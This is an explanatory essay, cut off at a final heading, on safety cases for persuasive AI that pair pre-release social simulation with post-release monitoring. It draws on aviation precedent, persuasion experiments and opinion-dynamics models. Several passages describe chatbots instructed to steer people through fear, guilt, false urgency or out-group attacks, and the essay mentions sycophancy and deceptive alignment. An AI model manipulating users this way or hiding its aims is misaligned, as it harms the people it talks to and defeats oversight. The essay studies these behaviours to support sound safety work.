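# Combining simulations of AI influence before release with monitoring thresholds after release

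## What is being proposed, and what problem does it address?

A persuasive AI system is one that can change people's beliefs or choices through what it says, whether or not anyone built it to. A general chatbot counts, since people ask it about politics, medicine and money and sometimes believe its answers. Before releasing such a system, a company may want to show its board or a regulator that the system's influence on the public will not do unacceptable harm.

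One way to argue this is to combine simulation before release with monitoring after it. Engineers call this general kind of argument a safety case. Before release, the company uses a social simulation, a computer model of many interacting people, to estimate how far opinions would move once the public has the system. After release, it measures usage, the spread of content and public opinion, and compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. The company has committed to act if the measurements cross a threshold.

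### Safety cases

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems.) They divide it into four components. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims and explains why the objective holds if they are all true. The evidence supports the smaller claims and can include test results, mathematical models, expert judgement and records of procedures. The scope is the conditions under which the case is valid, such as who has access to the system, which safeguards are running, and how long the case lasts before it must be redone. The developer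 bears the burden of proof, because reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators would set the goals, and companies would show how they met them. The offshore oil and rail industries later adopted safety cases after their own disasters.

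European aviation provides a numerical example. In January 2002 Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent, halved the minimum vertical distance between aircraft at cruising altitude from 2,000 feet to 1,000, a change known as "reduced vertical separation minima" (RVSM). Parry (2002), in *RVSM in Europe*, reported that the safety case's objective was a ceiling of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour from technical errors in height-keeping. Its scope was the airspace between roughly 29,000 and 41,000 feet. The evidence came from ground stations that measured how accurately aircraft held their height. The argument used a collision model that multiplies how often one aircraft passes directly over another by the probability that two aircraft meant to be 1,000 feet apart are at the same level. Two years into operation, Izquierdo (2004), in *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring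 Report 2004*, a draft for Eurocontrol, put these quantities at 8.09 × 10⁻³ and 3.62 × 10⁻⁹. Their product is 2.93 × 10⁻¹¹, about 1/85 of the ceiling.

Because Eurocontrol had written out its argument, outsiders could check it for gaps, and RVS, a German research group, found one. The argument established at most that the airspace met its target when aircraft flew without their automatic collision-avoidance equipment. It left open whether the airspace also met the target with the equipment working.

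### Why persuasion fits badly

So far, the usual argument in an AI safety case is inability, meaning that the system cannot do the harmful thing. Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe the standard structure in *Safety Cases*. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out strategies by which the system or its users could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies either. Developers train the system further on those tasks, in case it has the ability but has not shown it. If it still fails, they conclude that it cannot carry out the strategies. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same idea to hacking. Its risk model has a threat actor, a harm vector and a target, for example a non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

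This works because an attack is a sequence of steps. Someone who wants to build a weapon has to complete every step, so if the system doesn't help with the one that stops them, its help with the others isn't enough. Real analyses are less tidy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to map "model capability bottlenecks" and gives it 25 per cent for precision of method, partly because the developer never explained how it would identify the bottlenecks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends estimating expected harm, which means splitting each kind of misuse into scenarios and separating the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway. Both approaches still involve an actor who intends something and a final event that can be counted. The Californian and New York laws cited in the second paper also use countable events,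 namely more than 50 deaths and serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage.

Influence on opinion has no blocking step, meaning a step the system must complete for any harm to occur. A system that persuades half as well does perhaps half the harm, so a red team will not find a task that the system must fail for the harm to be zero, unless the system has no effect on anyone. A single conversation may shift one person's view slightly, which that person may not notice and nobody would call an injury. Any harm is the sum of these small effects over a great many people, which is what "diffuse harm" means.

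*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the name "trajectory neglect" to the habit of watching for vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents while harms build up through daily use. It is a position paper that uses the comparison with social media to suggest mechanisms to investigate, including repeated reassurance, selective exposure and growing personal profiles. It does not assume that repeated use of AI is harmful. That caution is right, because a chatbot can also talk people out of false beliefs, and a change of opinion is not a harm merely because a machine had a part in it. Developers' frameworks use the narrower term "harmful manipulation" for changing people's beliefs or behaviour by means, or with results, that harm them. Anyone who sets a limit on influence is therefore using it as a stand-in for a limit on harm, and has to justify doing so.

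Buhl and colleagues define catastrophic risk to include serious disruption of the social and political order, and they acknowledge in a footnote that safety cases may need separate arguments about the diffuse effects of widespread use. They nevertheless concentrate on capabilities, because developers' own frameworks did. There is also no standard method for assessing these effects. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks developers and governments to account for societal risks that compound over time, but reports that there is no consensus on how to estimate their likelihood or severity.

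The setting where a model is used also matters more for persuasion than for weapons. Habli and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI examine a model's capabilities in isolation from that setting. A model's persuasive effect depends mostly on the setting, because the same model talks to different people about different things in a coding tool than in a news app.

Then there is what people pass on. Influence can reach people who never used the system, through those who did; the term for this is spillover. A little arithmetic shows how much can hang on it. Suppose a system changes the minds of *D* users directly, and each person who changes their mind goes on to change, on average, *r* others, who do the same in turn. The total is *D*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …), which comes to *D*/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.2 the total is 1.25*D*. With *r* at 0.8 it is 5*D*. An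 experiment on individual users could measure the direct effect almost perfectly and leave the total uncertain by a factor of four. (Real populations are messier: *r* differs between people and subjects, and friends who argue back pull it down.)

Developers cannot directly test a system's influence on the real public without releasing the system, so they use a simulation. They combine the effect measured on individuals with a network of who talks to whom and some account of how people respond, then use the simulation to estimate the effect on the population.

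*r* and similar measures now come from a model of society, and the simulated people may be poor stand-ins for real ones. When a language model generates their words and choices, they tend to act like what *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls an "average persona", with less variety than a real population. Spread may well depend on people who are not average. Before release, nothing else in the argument covers the step from individuals to a population, so if the simulation gets that step wrong, the developer will have no other evidence about it until real people use the system. Monitoring is added to provide that evidence.

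### The argument as four claims

No published safety case appears to combine a social simulation with monitoring after release. The closest work is *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a framework for safety cases about a system that manipulates its developer's employees. The four claims below are therefore a reconstruction of what a developer would have to argue, not a template issued by any company or institute.

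1. The simulation predicts that the system's influence will stay below a stated limit.
2. If the prediction is wrong by an amount that matters, monitoring will show it within a stated time.
3. A crossed threshold leads to action that stops the excess influence.
4. The harm done before that action is tolerable.

Claim 1 needs a measurable limit, such as a maximum change in the average answer to a survey question over three months. The limit could also be comparative. Buhl and colleagues mention the standard that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver, and a developer might promise that a new product will have no more influence than the one it replaces. The claim also needs effects measured in experiments on people, as inputs to the simulation, and a record of how the simulation has done on cases where the human outcome is known. The developer should also show how much the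 simulation's result changes when the doubtful assumptions change, especially *r*.

A number from a simulation does not by itself establish a fact about a real population. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses this kind of inference as substitution, the step that converts "something measured" into "something useful". The step relies on a theory from outside the safety case, here a theory of how opinions spread, and the case has to show that the theory is appropriate and that the developer has applied it soundly.

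Claim 1 can fail in two ways. The simulation may estimate that the system's influence is above the limit, in which case the developer has no argument for releasing the system in that form. Or it may estimate that the influence is well below the limit, but nobody has good reason to believe the simulation. The second failure is more dangerous because it can be mistaken for success.

For claim 2, the developer needs signals, which are quantities it can measure after release, such as the share of conversations about politics. These signals must respond to the system's influence and not only to the news, so the developer needs a comparison, such as a holdout group of randomly chosen users who do not get the new system. The test also needs enough statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. At a minimum, monitoring must be able to distinguish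 the predicted influence from the limit, which may take a very large sample or a very long time if the two are close.

Buhl and colleagues already advise developers to track, after release, the quantities that their safety case relies on. Their example is the success rate of a technique for making a model refuse harmful requests, which a developer can estimate from records of its own product. Public opinion, however, has to be measured outside the product, and many things besides the model affect it.

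Safety monitoring in aviation has been limited by missing data. For his overall risk estimate in 2004, which covers human error as well as faulty altimeters, Izquierdo had 51 reports of altitude deviations from a four-month campaign and could use 29 of them. Some regions reported no events, and he could not tell how much of that was good flying and how much was failure to report. He therefore gave a range, 0.81 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.97 × 10⁻⁹, against a ceiling of 5 × 10⁻⁹. He judged the airspace "tolerably safe" but warned in the same summary that the missing reports prevented full confidence. ICAO's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026), which the United Nations' aviation agency received from its monitoring body for the Middle East, still has this problem. It puts the overall risk there at 9.278 × 10⁻¹⁰, well under the same ceiling, but it leaves out the airspace around Damascus for lack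 of data and notes that weak reporting by several states reduces confidence in the result. These gaps exist even though instruments can record collisions and altitudes. If claim 2 fails for influence, a year of monitoring that finds no problems is not evidence of safety, and the argument depends on the simulation alone.

Claim 3 concerns triggers, which are preset values of a signal at which someone must take a stated action. The developer has to show that a named person has the authority to act, that the action is technically possible, and that it reduces influence once taken. Withdrawing a chatbot stops new conversations, but it does not restore the opinions people held before or stop them from repeating what they learned. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take the model back. Controllers in European airspace could reverse their change more easily, because on reports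 of turbulence they could suspend the new rule and put aircraft at least 2,000 feet apart again.

People may also break commitments that are expensive to keep. Joe Sultana, who managed the European programme, told Parry that Eurocontrol should have monitored 90 per cent of the flights made by each combination of operator and aircraft type before deciding to proceed, but "we went for a 'go' decision with not enough aircraft having been monitored." Eurocontrol filled part of the gap with portable units. Sultana denied that the pace was too fast, though he conceded that airlines had pressed for speed. If an industry with strong regulators and a long safety tradition bends its monitoring plan under commercial pressure, an AI developer's promise to withdraw a profitable product deserves at least as much suspicion. If claim 3 fails, monitoring will document the harm well but do nothing to stop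 it.

Claim 4 concerns the period between the start of excess influence and the end of it. If excess influence changes *e* minds a week, monitoring takes *T* weeks to reveal it and the developer takes *A* weeks to respond, then about *e*(*T* + *A*) people change their minds before the influence stops, not counting anyone they go on to persuade. Evidence for *T* and *A* comes from the work on claims 2 and 3. *e* is harder to estimate, and the estimate cannot come from the same simulation, because claim 4 matters precisely when the simulation is wrong. The developer needs an independent upper bound on *e*, for instance one based on the largest effects seen in experiments and the number of users.

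Somebody must then decide what is tolerable, because measurement can't settle that. Claim 4 can fail because of timing alone. If a vote takes place three weeks after release and monitoring needs six weeks, any damage will already be in the result, even if the prediction was honest, the monitoring was sound and the developer was ready to act. The developer can address a weak claim 4 by releasing to fewer people at first, which lowers *e*, or by waiting until after the vote. However, a smaller release also leaves less data for claim 2.

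### Two simpler arguments

Releasing on the simulation alone, without monitoring, has some advantages. A simulation exposes no one to the system, lets the developer compare several designs before choosing one, and, if it is accurate, lets the developer prevent harm instead of recording it. However, the decision to release would then depend entirely on claim 1, and the developer would not find out after release if that claim was false. This might be acceptable for a model with a long record of correct forecasts, but simulations of AI influence have no such record.

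The other simple argument keeps the monitoring and drops the simulation. Its defenders can point out that it measures real people, and that a doubtful model may do worse than nothing if it gives a board false comfort. The nearest real case dates from April 2025. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company moved persuasion out of the framework by which it assesses severe risks. It would rely instead on its Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), on restrictions on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations into misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be shifting away from persuasion as a core risk category, perhaps towards treating it as a matter for society and regulators or for its usage rules. (Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, includes harmful manipulation among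 its risks.)

OpenAI's policy only roughly matches monitoring alone. Restrictions on use are safeguards, and investigations into misuse are aimed at people who abuse the product. A user who asks an ordinary question and comes away with a slightly different opinion has broken no rule, so nobody investigates. Proper monitoring of influence would have to cover such users too.

Even good monitoring has two weaknesses on its own. It gives no reason to accept the first weeks of exposure, before there are any data. The company's analysts can also find an innocent explanation for almost any reading unless a prediction is registered, meaning that the forecast and its method of measurement are fixed in writing before anyone sees the outcome.

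The combined argument is meant to cover both weaknesses. The simulation provides a reason to allow the first exposure and a prediction to compare with the measurements, while monitoring limits how long a wrong prediction can go uncorrected. But the combination also makes it easy to dodge criticism. Its defenders can answer doubts about the simulation by saying that monitoring will catch any error, and doubts about the monitoring by saying that the simulation has already shown the effect to be small. Using both answers is circular unless each claim has its own evidence.

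### The criticism from safety science

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have adopted the safety case. In older industries, they write, a safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until decommissioning. In the AI literature, it has largely become a justification that developers write once the system is finished. The developers test the system, find no dangerous behaviour, and conclude that it is safe to deploy. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only part of that process. They single out Clymer and colleagues for confining the case to a "deployment window".

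AI researchers recommend safety cases because industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that if researchers abandon those industries' methods, they can no longer appeal to that experience. They also criticize details, such as a claim in one published AI case that rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. A developer who attached a simulation result directly to claim 1 would be making the same mistake.

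Feakins and colleagues also object that Clymer and colleagues define catastrophe by billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a fault in a system becomes a hazard only at that scale, and who decides. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, which can cause psychological harm and amplify bias that such a definition can leave out. The analysis would omit a diffuse hazard that caused no identifiable deaths, even if it affected many people.

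The charge that AI safety cases stop at release is too strong for some of the work. Buhl and colleagues call the safety case a living document and tell developers to name in advance the conditions that would force an update. Feakins and colleagues, who make the charge, acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss later stages, though briefly. Habli and colleagues concede that older industries adopted safety cases because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. They also concede that the exercise can decay into paperwork, as the review after the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 found. (Ibrahim Habli is an author of both the Feakins and Habli papers, so the two are not independent.) The critics know the method well and their reasoned case for continuity is valuable, but it is not empirical evidence.

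The combined argument meets part of the criticism, because it continues after release and the developer states beforehand what would count against it. But it starts only once the system is finished, and safety engineers would begin earlier. In the order that Feakins and colleagues describe, developers first try to eliminate a hazard, then to reduce it by changing the design or limiting the consequences, and only then does a named risk owner decide whether to accept what remains. For a persuasive system, developers would check whether the training rewards flattery, and change it if so, before simulating a population. Feakins and colleagues' worked example covers weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a system hides its real aims, but they do not try the method on a harm made up of millions of small changes in people's opinions.

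## How far do AI systems move opinions in experiments on people?

A simulation of influence on a population needs a starting value for how far one conversation moves one person. Four recent studies, with about 100,000 participants in total, provide such values. When researchers told a chatbot to argue one side of a policy question, a conversation of about ten minutes moved the average answer by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift had disappeared when the researchers asked again months later.

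### The shift right after a conversation

The largest of the studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Its 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK, each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with the model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight persuasion strategies at random. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

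The average effect was 9.4 points, which could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. It is not the percentage of people who changed sides, so a simulation that counts changed minds needs more data than this average.

OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points in its August 2024 version and by 11.8 in its March 2025 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. The difference of 3.2 points is twice the 1.6 points that the researchers estimated a model would gain from training with ten times as much computation. A starting value taken from one version of a product could therefore be out of date after a routine update, which is a good reason to specify the version in the scope of the safety case.

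Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added 0.4 points. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, at 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30 per cent of that system's claims were inaccurate, against 16 per cent on average. These estimates of persuasion are useful for claim 4, which needs an upper bound on influence that is drawn from outside the simulation.

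In the same week, *Nature* published a study of elections, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). Chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with 2,306 participants in the United States before the 2024 American election, and for the leading candidates with 1,530 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland in 2025. The Americans' preference between the candidates moved by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. That is less than half the usual effect on British policy questions, perhaps because people had firmer views of two famous candidates than of most policies.

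Anyone who borrows a number from this study has to check what it compares. In Canada, people who talked with the chatbot for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked with the chatbot for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. But the second chatbot was pulling the other way. Measured from before to after the conversation, the chatbot for Carney gained him 5.0 points. A simulation that used 8.4 for the effect of one chatbot, compared with none, would overstate it by about two thirds. (The before-and-after figure has its own weakness, because no untreated group shows how much answers drift anyway.)

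Sources also disagree about what the participants knew. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, says they knew the AI would try to persuade them. The supplement by Lin and colleagues says the Americans were told beforehand that the AI was neutral and learned of its instructions only in the debriefing. If the supplement is right, the American result may be closer to what happens when people trust a chatbot and don't expect it to try to persuade them.

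### Are the systems better than human persuaders?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several current models against people likely to be persuasive. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in the UK. Three of them were on policy opinions and used models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In those three, the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

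| Human persuaders | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said at points in their own conversations.

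The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show which matters more, but it suggests that the AI's lead comes from the volume of its writing rather than any deep insight into people.

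A meta-analysis published in December 2025 seems to contradict these findings. It pooled earlier comparisons and found no significant average difference between AI and human persuaders (*g* = 0.02, where *g* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation). If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.02 is half a point. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that an older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang found a similar result for attitudes and behaviour, based on 121 experiments with 53,977 participants.

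The results are compatible, mainly because the studies used different comparison groups. Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points relative to the control group, so an AI that only matched them would too. The meta-analysis compares AI with human persuaders, while a simulation needs to compare it with whatever the user would otherwise have done, which may be nothing. "Human persuasion" also covers very different things. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), it is a video of 30 to 60 seconds, which is a much weaker comparison than a debating champion with a day to prepare.

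Format may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Huang and Wang pooled one-way messages, such as AI newscasts, with live chat. In Hackenburg and colleagues' large 2025 study, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41 per cent with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with GPT-4.5. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

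A meta-analysis also mostly describes older models, because it can pool only finished studies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. GPT-4 is several generations older than the models in the 2026 experiments. Finally, an average near zero can come from studies that differ widely, with AI ahead in some and behind in others. The recent conversation experiments are the better guide for a developer about to release a conversational product, though the developer would still have to repeat them with its own model.

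### Counting manipulative tactics

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study for Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference between persuading people with accurate facts and frightening them into agreement. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option.

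For some participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. For others, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read flip cards that favoured one option. The results are odds relative to that group, so a simulation that works in points on a scale can't use them directly.

The researchers measured separately how often the model used manipulative tactics and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. They listed eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and turning people against an out-group, and had another language model check every reply in the policy experiments for them. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given the goal without those instructions.

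The model instructed to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other version. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more than the flip cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the instruction to manipulate made the model more effective on one of four measures. On supplements, it made people more likely to switch sides. The lack of a significant difference on public policy doesn't prove that manipulative tactics have no effect, but it does mean that their frequency can't be used as a measure of success.

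Among individual tactics, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on an out-group were associated with more. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random. A model may appeal to fear because the person is resisting, and the resistance would then explain the smaller change in belief.

A developer that monitors its product by counting such tactics could misjudge its influence. If the share of replies containing them fell from 30 per cent to 9, the developer might report that the product had become less influential, but in the policy experiments a difference of that size came with no detectable loss of persuasion. The count could also stay flat while influence rose, because the list of tactics omits the strongest known way to increase persuasion, which is to make more checkable claims. In Hackenburg and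 colleagues' 2026 study, the average number of these claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

Counting claims might therefore be a better signal of influence than counting tactics. But the researchers found this relationship among persuaders who were all arguing for a side. In ordinary use, a long, factual answer about pensions may not change anyone's opinion, so a developer would have to show that the relationship still holds. Counting tactics is still worthwhile for checking that manipulation is rare. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their reasoning. A developer can fairly promise to keep it rare, but keeping that promise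 doesn't show that the product has little influence on opinion.

The DeepMind study also shows that results from one country or subject may not hold in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed significant differences, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. Most of the figures in points come from experiments on British adults' views of British policies, so a simulation of Indian users' views on health would need its own experiments.

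### What remains a month later

Most of what a simulation has to predict happens weeks after a conversation, when people vote or answer surveys, so the opinion shift measured right after the conversation is the wrong number to use. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again after one month, for GPT-4o only, and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

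Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained after more than a month. They estimated this indirectly, by checking whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point at the follow-up. A direct comparison of people who had talked with the Harris chatbot and people who had talked with the Trump chatbot gave a similar estimate, 26 per cent of the original effect, but it was not significantly different from zero. On voting intentions, the direct comparison still showed an effect for Harris and none for Trump.

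They defend the indirect method because the direct one has too little statistical power when effects have shrunk, and they ran simulations to show this. But the simulations assume that the first survey answer is exact, and real answers vary. Someone whose settled view is 50 may carelessly answer 40 at first, then 50 after the conversation and 50 again a month later, and the method would count this as lasting persuasion. The direct comparison is therefore the safer starting value, even though it is uncertain.

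The longest follow-up is in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little less weight than the main results.

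These figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly, though the comparison is rough because the models and issues differ between the studies. If people lost the same fraction of the effect every month and 40 per cent was left after one month, 16 per cent would be left after two and 1 per cent after five. The 2026 study found about 14 per cent after five to ten months, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is about 3 per cent. A simulation that assumes a constant rate of loss would underestimate the long-run effect if fitted to the first month, and overestimate the first-month effect if fitted to the long run.

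### From opinions to actions

What people do is a separate quantity again, and a simulation can't derive it from the shift in opinion by a fixed conversion rate. In the DeepMind study, the model changed people's beliefs about public policy and made them more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to give up part of their payment for the cause. With investments it was the other way round, since people did put money behind their new view but were not significantly more willing to consult an adviser. With supplements, beliefs moved and neither kind of action did. (The charities and products were inventions, though participants didn't know that.)

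In a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another pound and could no longer detect either effect.

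This is good evidence that AI can get people to act, but the act was small and came straight after the conversation. We can infer little from it about voting, which may come weeks later and depends heavily on habit and party loyalty. The closest evidence on votes comes from Lin and colleagues, who asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day but did not observe how they voted. Talking with the Harris chatbot raised the share who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and talking with the Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4 points.

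### What the experiments cannot supply

All four studies measured systems that were instructed to persuade. Ordinary chatbots mostly have no such instructions, though the 2026 study cites evidence that everyday conversations about politics can also shift views. The figures above are therefore too high, probably by a lot, as starting values for a general assistant, but about right for a campaign that uses the same model to message voters.

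The researchers also recruited and paid their participants. In the 2025 study, people could leave after two rounds without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average, so they can't have found it too tedious. But they had already signed up for a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt whether people would hold long, demanding political conversations with an AI in ordinary life. The people most willing to do so may already care about politics, and they may be harder or easier to persuade than others.

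The change in a population's average opinion is the lasting effect of a conversation multiplied by the share of people who have one. If a conversation moves a person by 10 points and 40 per cent of that remains after a month, the average opinion will have moved by 0.04 points a month later if 1 per cent of the population has such a conversation, and by 0.8 points if 20 per cent do. The experiments estimate the effect of a conversation to within a factor of two or three, but estimates of how many people have one could be wrong by a factor of twenty. Records of real usage would therefore reduce the overall uncertainty much more than a better persuasion experiment would.

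Talking with a chatbot every day might shift a person's opinions further each week, or the shift might stop as the person hears the same arguments again. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the open questions in their 2026 study, along with what the conversations replace. If an hour with a chatbot replaces an hour of partisan television, its net effect could be small or even helpful.

Participants also heard only one side, from one persuader, with no reply from a rival chatbot, a newspaper or a relative before the second survey. In an election, both sides would use the same tools, and some of their effects would cancel out. The net effect depends on which side has the better system and the larger audience, and anyone building a simulation has to make assumptions about both.

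None of the four studies measured what participants told other people afterwards, so they give no estimate of the spillover rate *r*, which in the earlier arithmetic could make the total effect anything from 1.25 to 5 times the direct one. A participant who moved by 10 points might repeat the chatbot's arguments to friends that evening or never mention them. Most of the shift also fades within weeks, so people who discuss a subject only occasionally may have drifted back before they pass anything on.

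## How is the spread of AI influence simulated, and do the simulations match people?

Estimating spillover before release requires simulation. Researchers use agent-based models, in which each simulated person reacts to the others. Older versions update people's opinions with a formula, while newer ones use a language model to write what each person says and choose what they do. Language models are fairly good at predicting which of several messages will change people's opinions most, but much worse at predicting how much opinions will change or how people respond to each other. Hardly anyone has compared a simulated population with a real one.

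### Opinions as weighted averages

Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, write out four classical formulas. The simplest dates from 1974 and bears the name of Morris DeGroot. Everyone has an opinion expressed as a number, and at each step everyone adopts a weighted average of the opinions around them, including their own:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

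Here *x*ⱼ(*t*) is person *j*'s opinion at step *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives it. Each person's weights add up to 1. The model can include an AI system as one more contact, with its own weight and an opinion that never changes.

Suppose three people rate their support for charging drivers to enter a city centre, from 0 to 100. Ana starts at 20, Ben at 50 and Cem at 80. Ana and Cem each give a weight of 0.8 to their own opinion and 0.2 to Ben's. Ben gives 0.6 to his own opinion and 0.2 to each of theirs. Ben then starts consulting a chatbot that argues for the charge from a position of 90. He gives it a weight of 0.2 and reduces the weight on his own opinion to 0.4. After one step, his rating is the weighted average 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 58.

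| | Start | Two steps without the chatbot | One step with it | Two steps with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 30.8 | 26 | 32.4 |
| Ben | 50 | 50 | 58 | 61.2 |
| Cem | 80 | 69.2 | 74 | 70.8 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 52.7 | 54.8 |

After two steps, the chatbot has raised the average by 4.8 points. Ana and Cem have never used it, but they listen to Ben, so each is 1.6 points higher than they would otherwise have been, an effect called spillover.

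If Ben keeps consulting the chatbot, all three people end up at 90. A smaller weight only delays this, because the chatbot never changes its position and everyone else gives way a little at every step. This is a consequence of the formula and tells us nothing about real people. Friedkin and Johnsen's formula of 1990 lets people hold on to an original opinion, *s*ᵢ:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *α*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + (1 − *α*ᵢ) *s*ᵢ

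The number *α*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how open person *i* is to influence. When *α* is 0.5 for all three people, the average settles at 52.3 with the chatbot, compared with 50 without it.

In other formulas, people ignore views that differ from their own by more than a set limit and put the unused weight back on their own opinion. If the limit is 35 points, Ben ignores a chatbot at 90 and stays at 50. A chatbot at 80 is within the limit and moves him to 58.4 in two steps, so the more moderate chatbot influences him more.

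In the long run, the same chatbot with the same weight shifts the average by 40 points, by 2.3 or by nothing, depending on how the modeller assumes people listen. The experiments help somewhat in choosing between these assumptions. In DeGroot's formula, if Ben gives up the chatbot, the group's average stays at its shifted value. People in the experiments mostly drifted back over some months, but not all the way. This fits a model with anchors, though the anchors may move a little too.

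Choosing the weights is harder, partly because a chatbot has no position that anyone can look up. Suppose an experiment shows that a conversation moves someone from 50 to 60. The weight is 0.25 if the chatbot's position counts as 90, but 0.5 if it counts as 70. Berjawi and colleagues had data on real users, so they could estimate how stubborn each user was from how closely the user's later opinions followed their own earlier opinions and those of their contacts. A developer has no such data before anyone has used the product.

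### Simulated people who write

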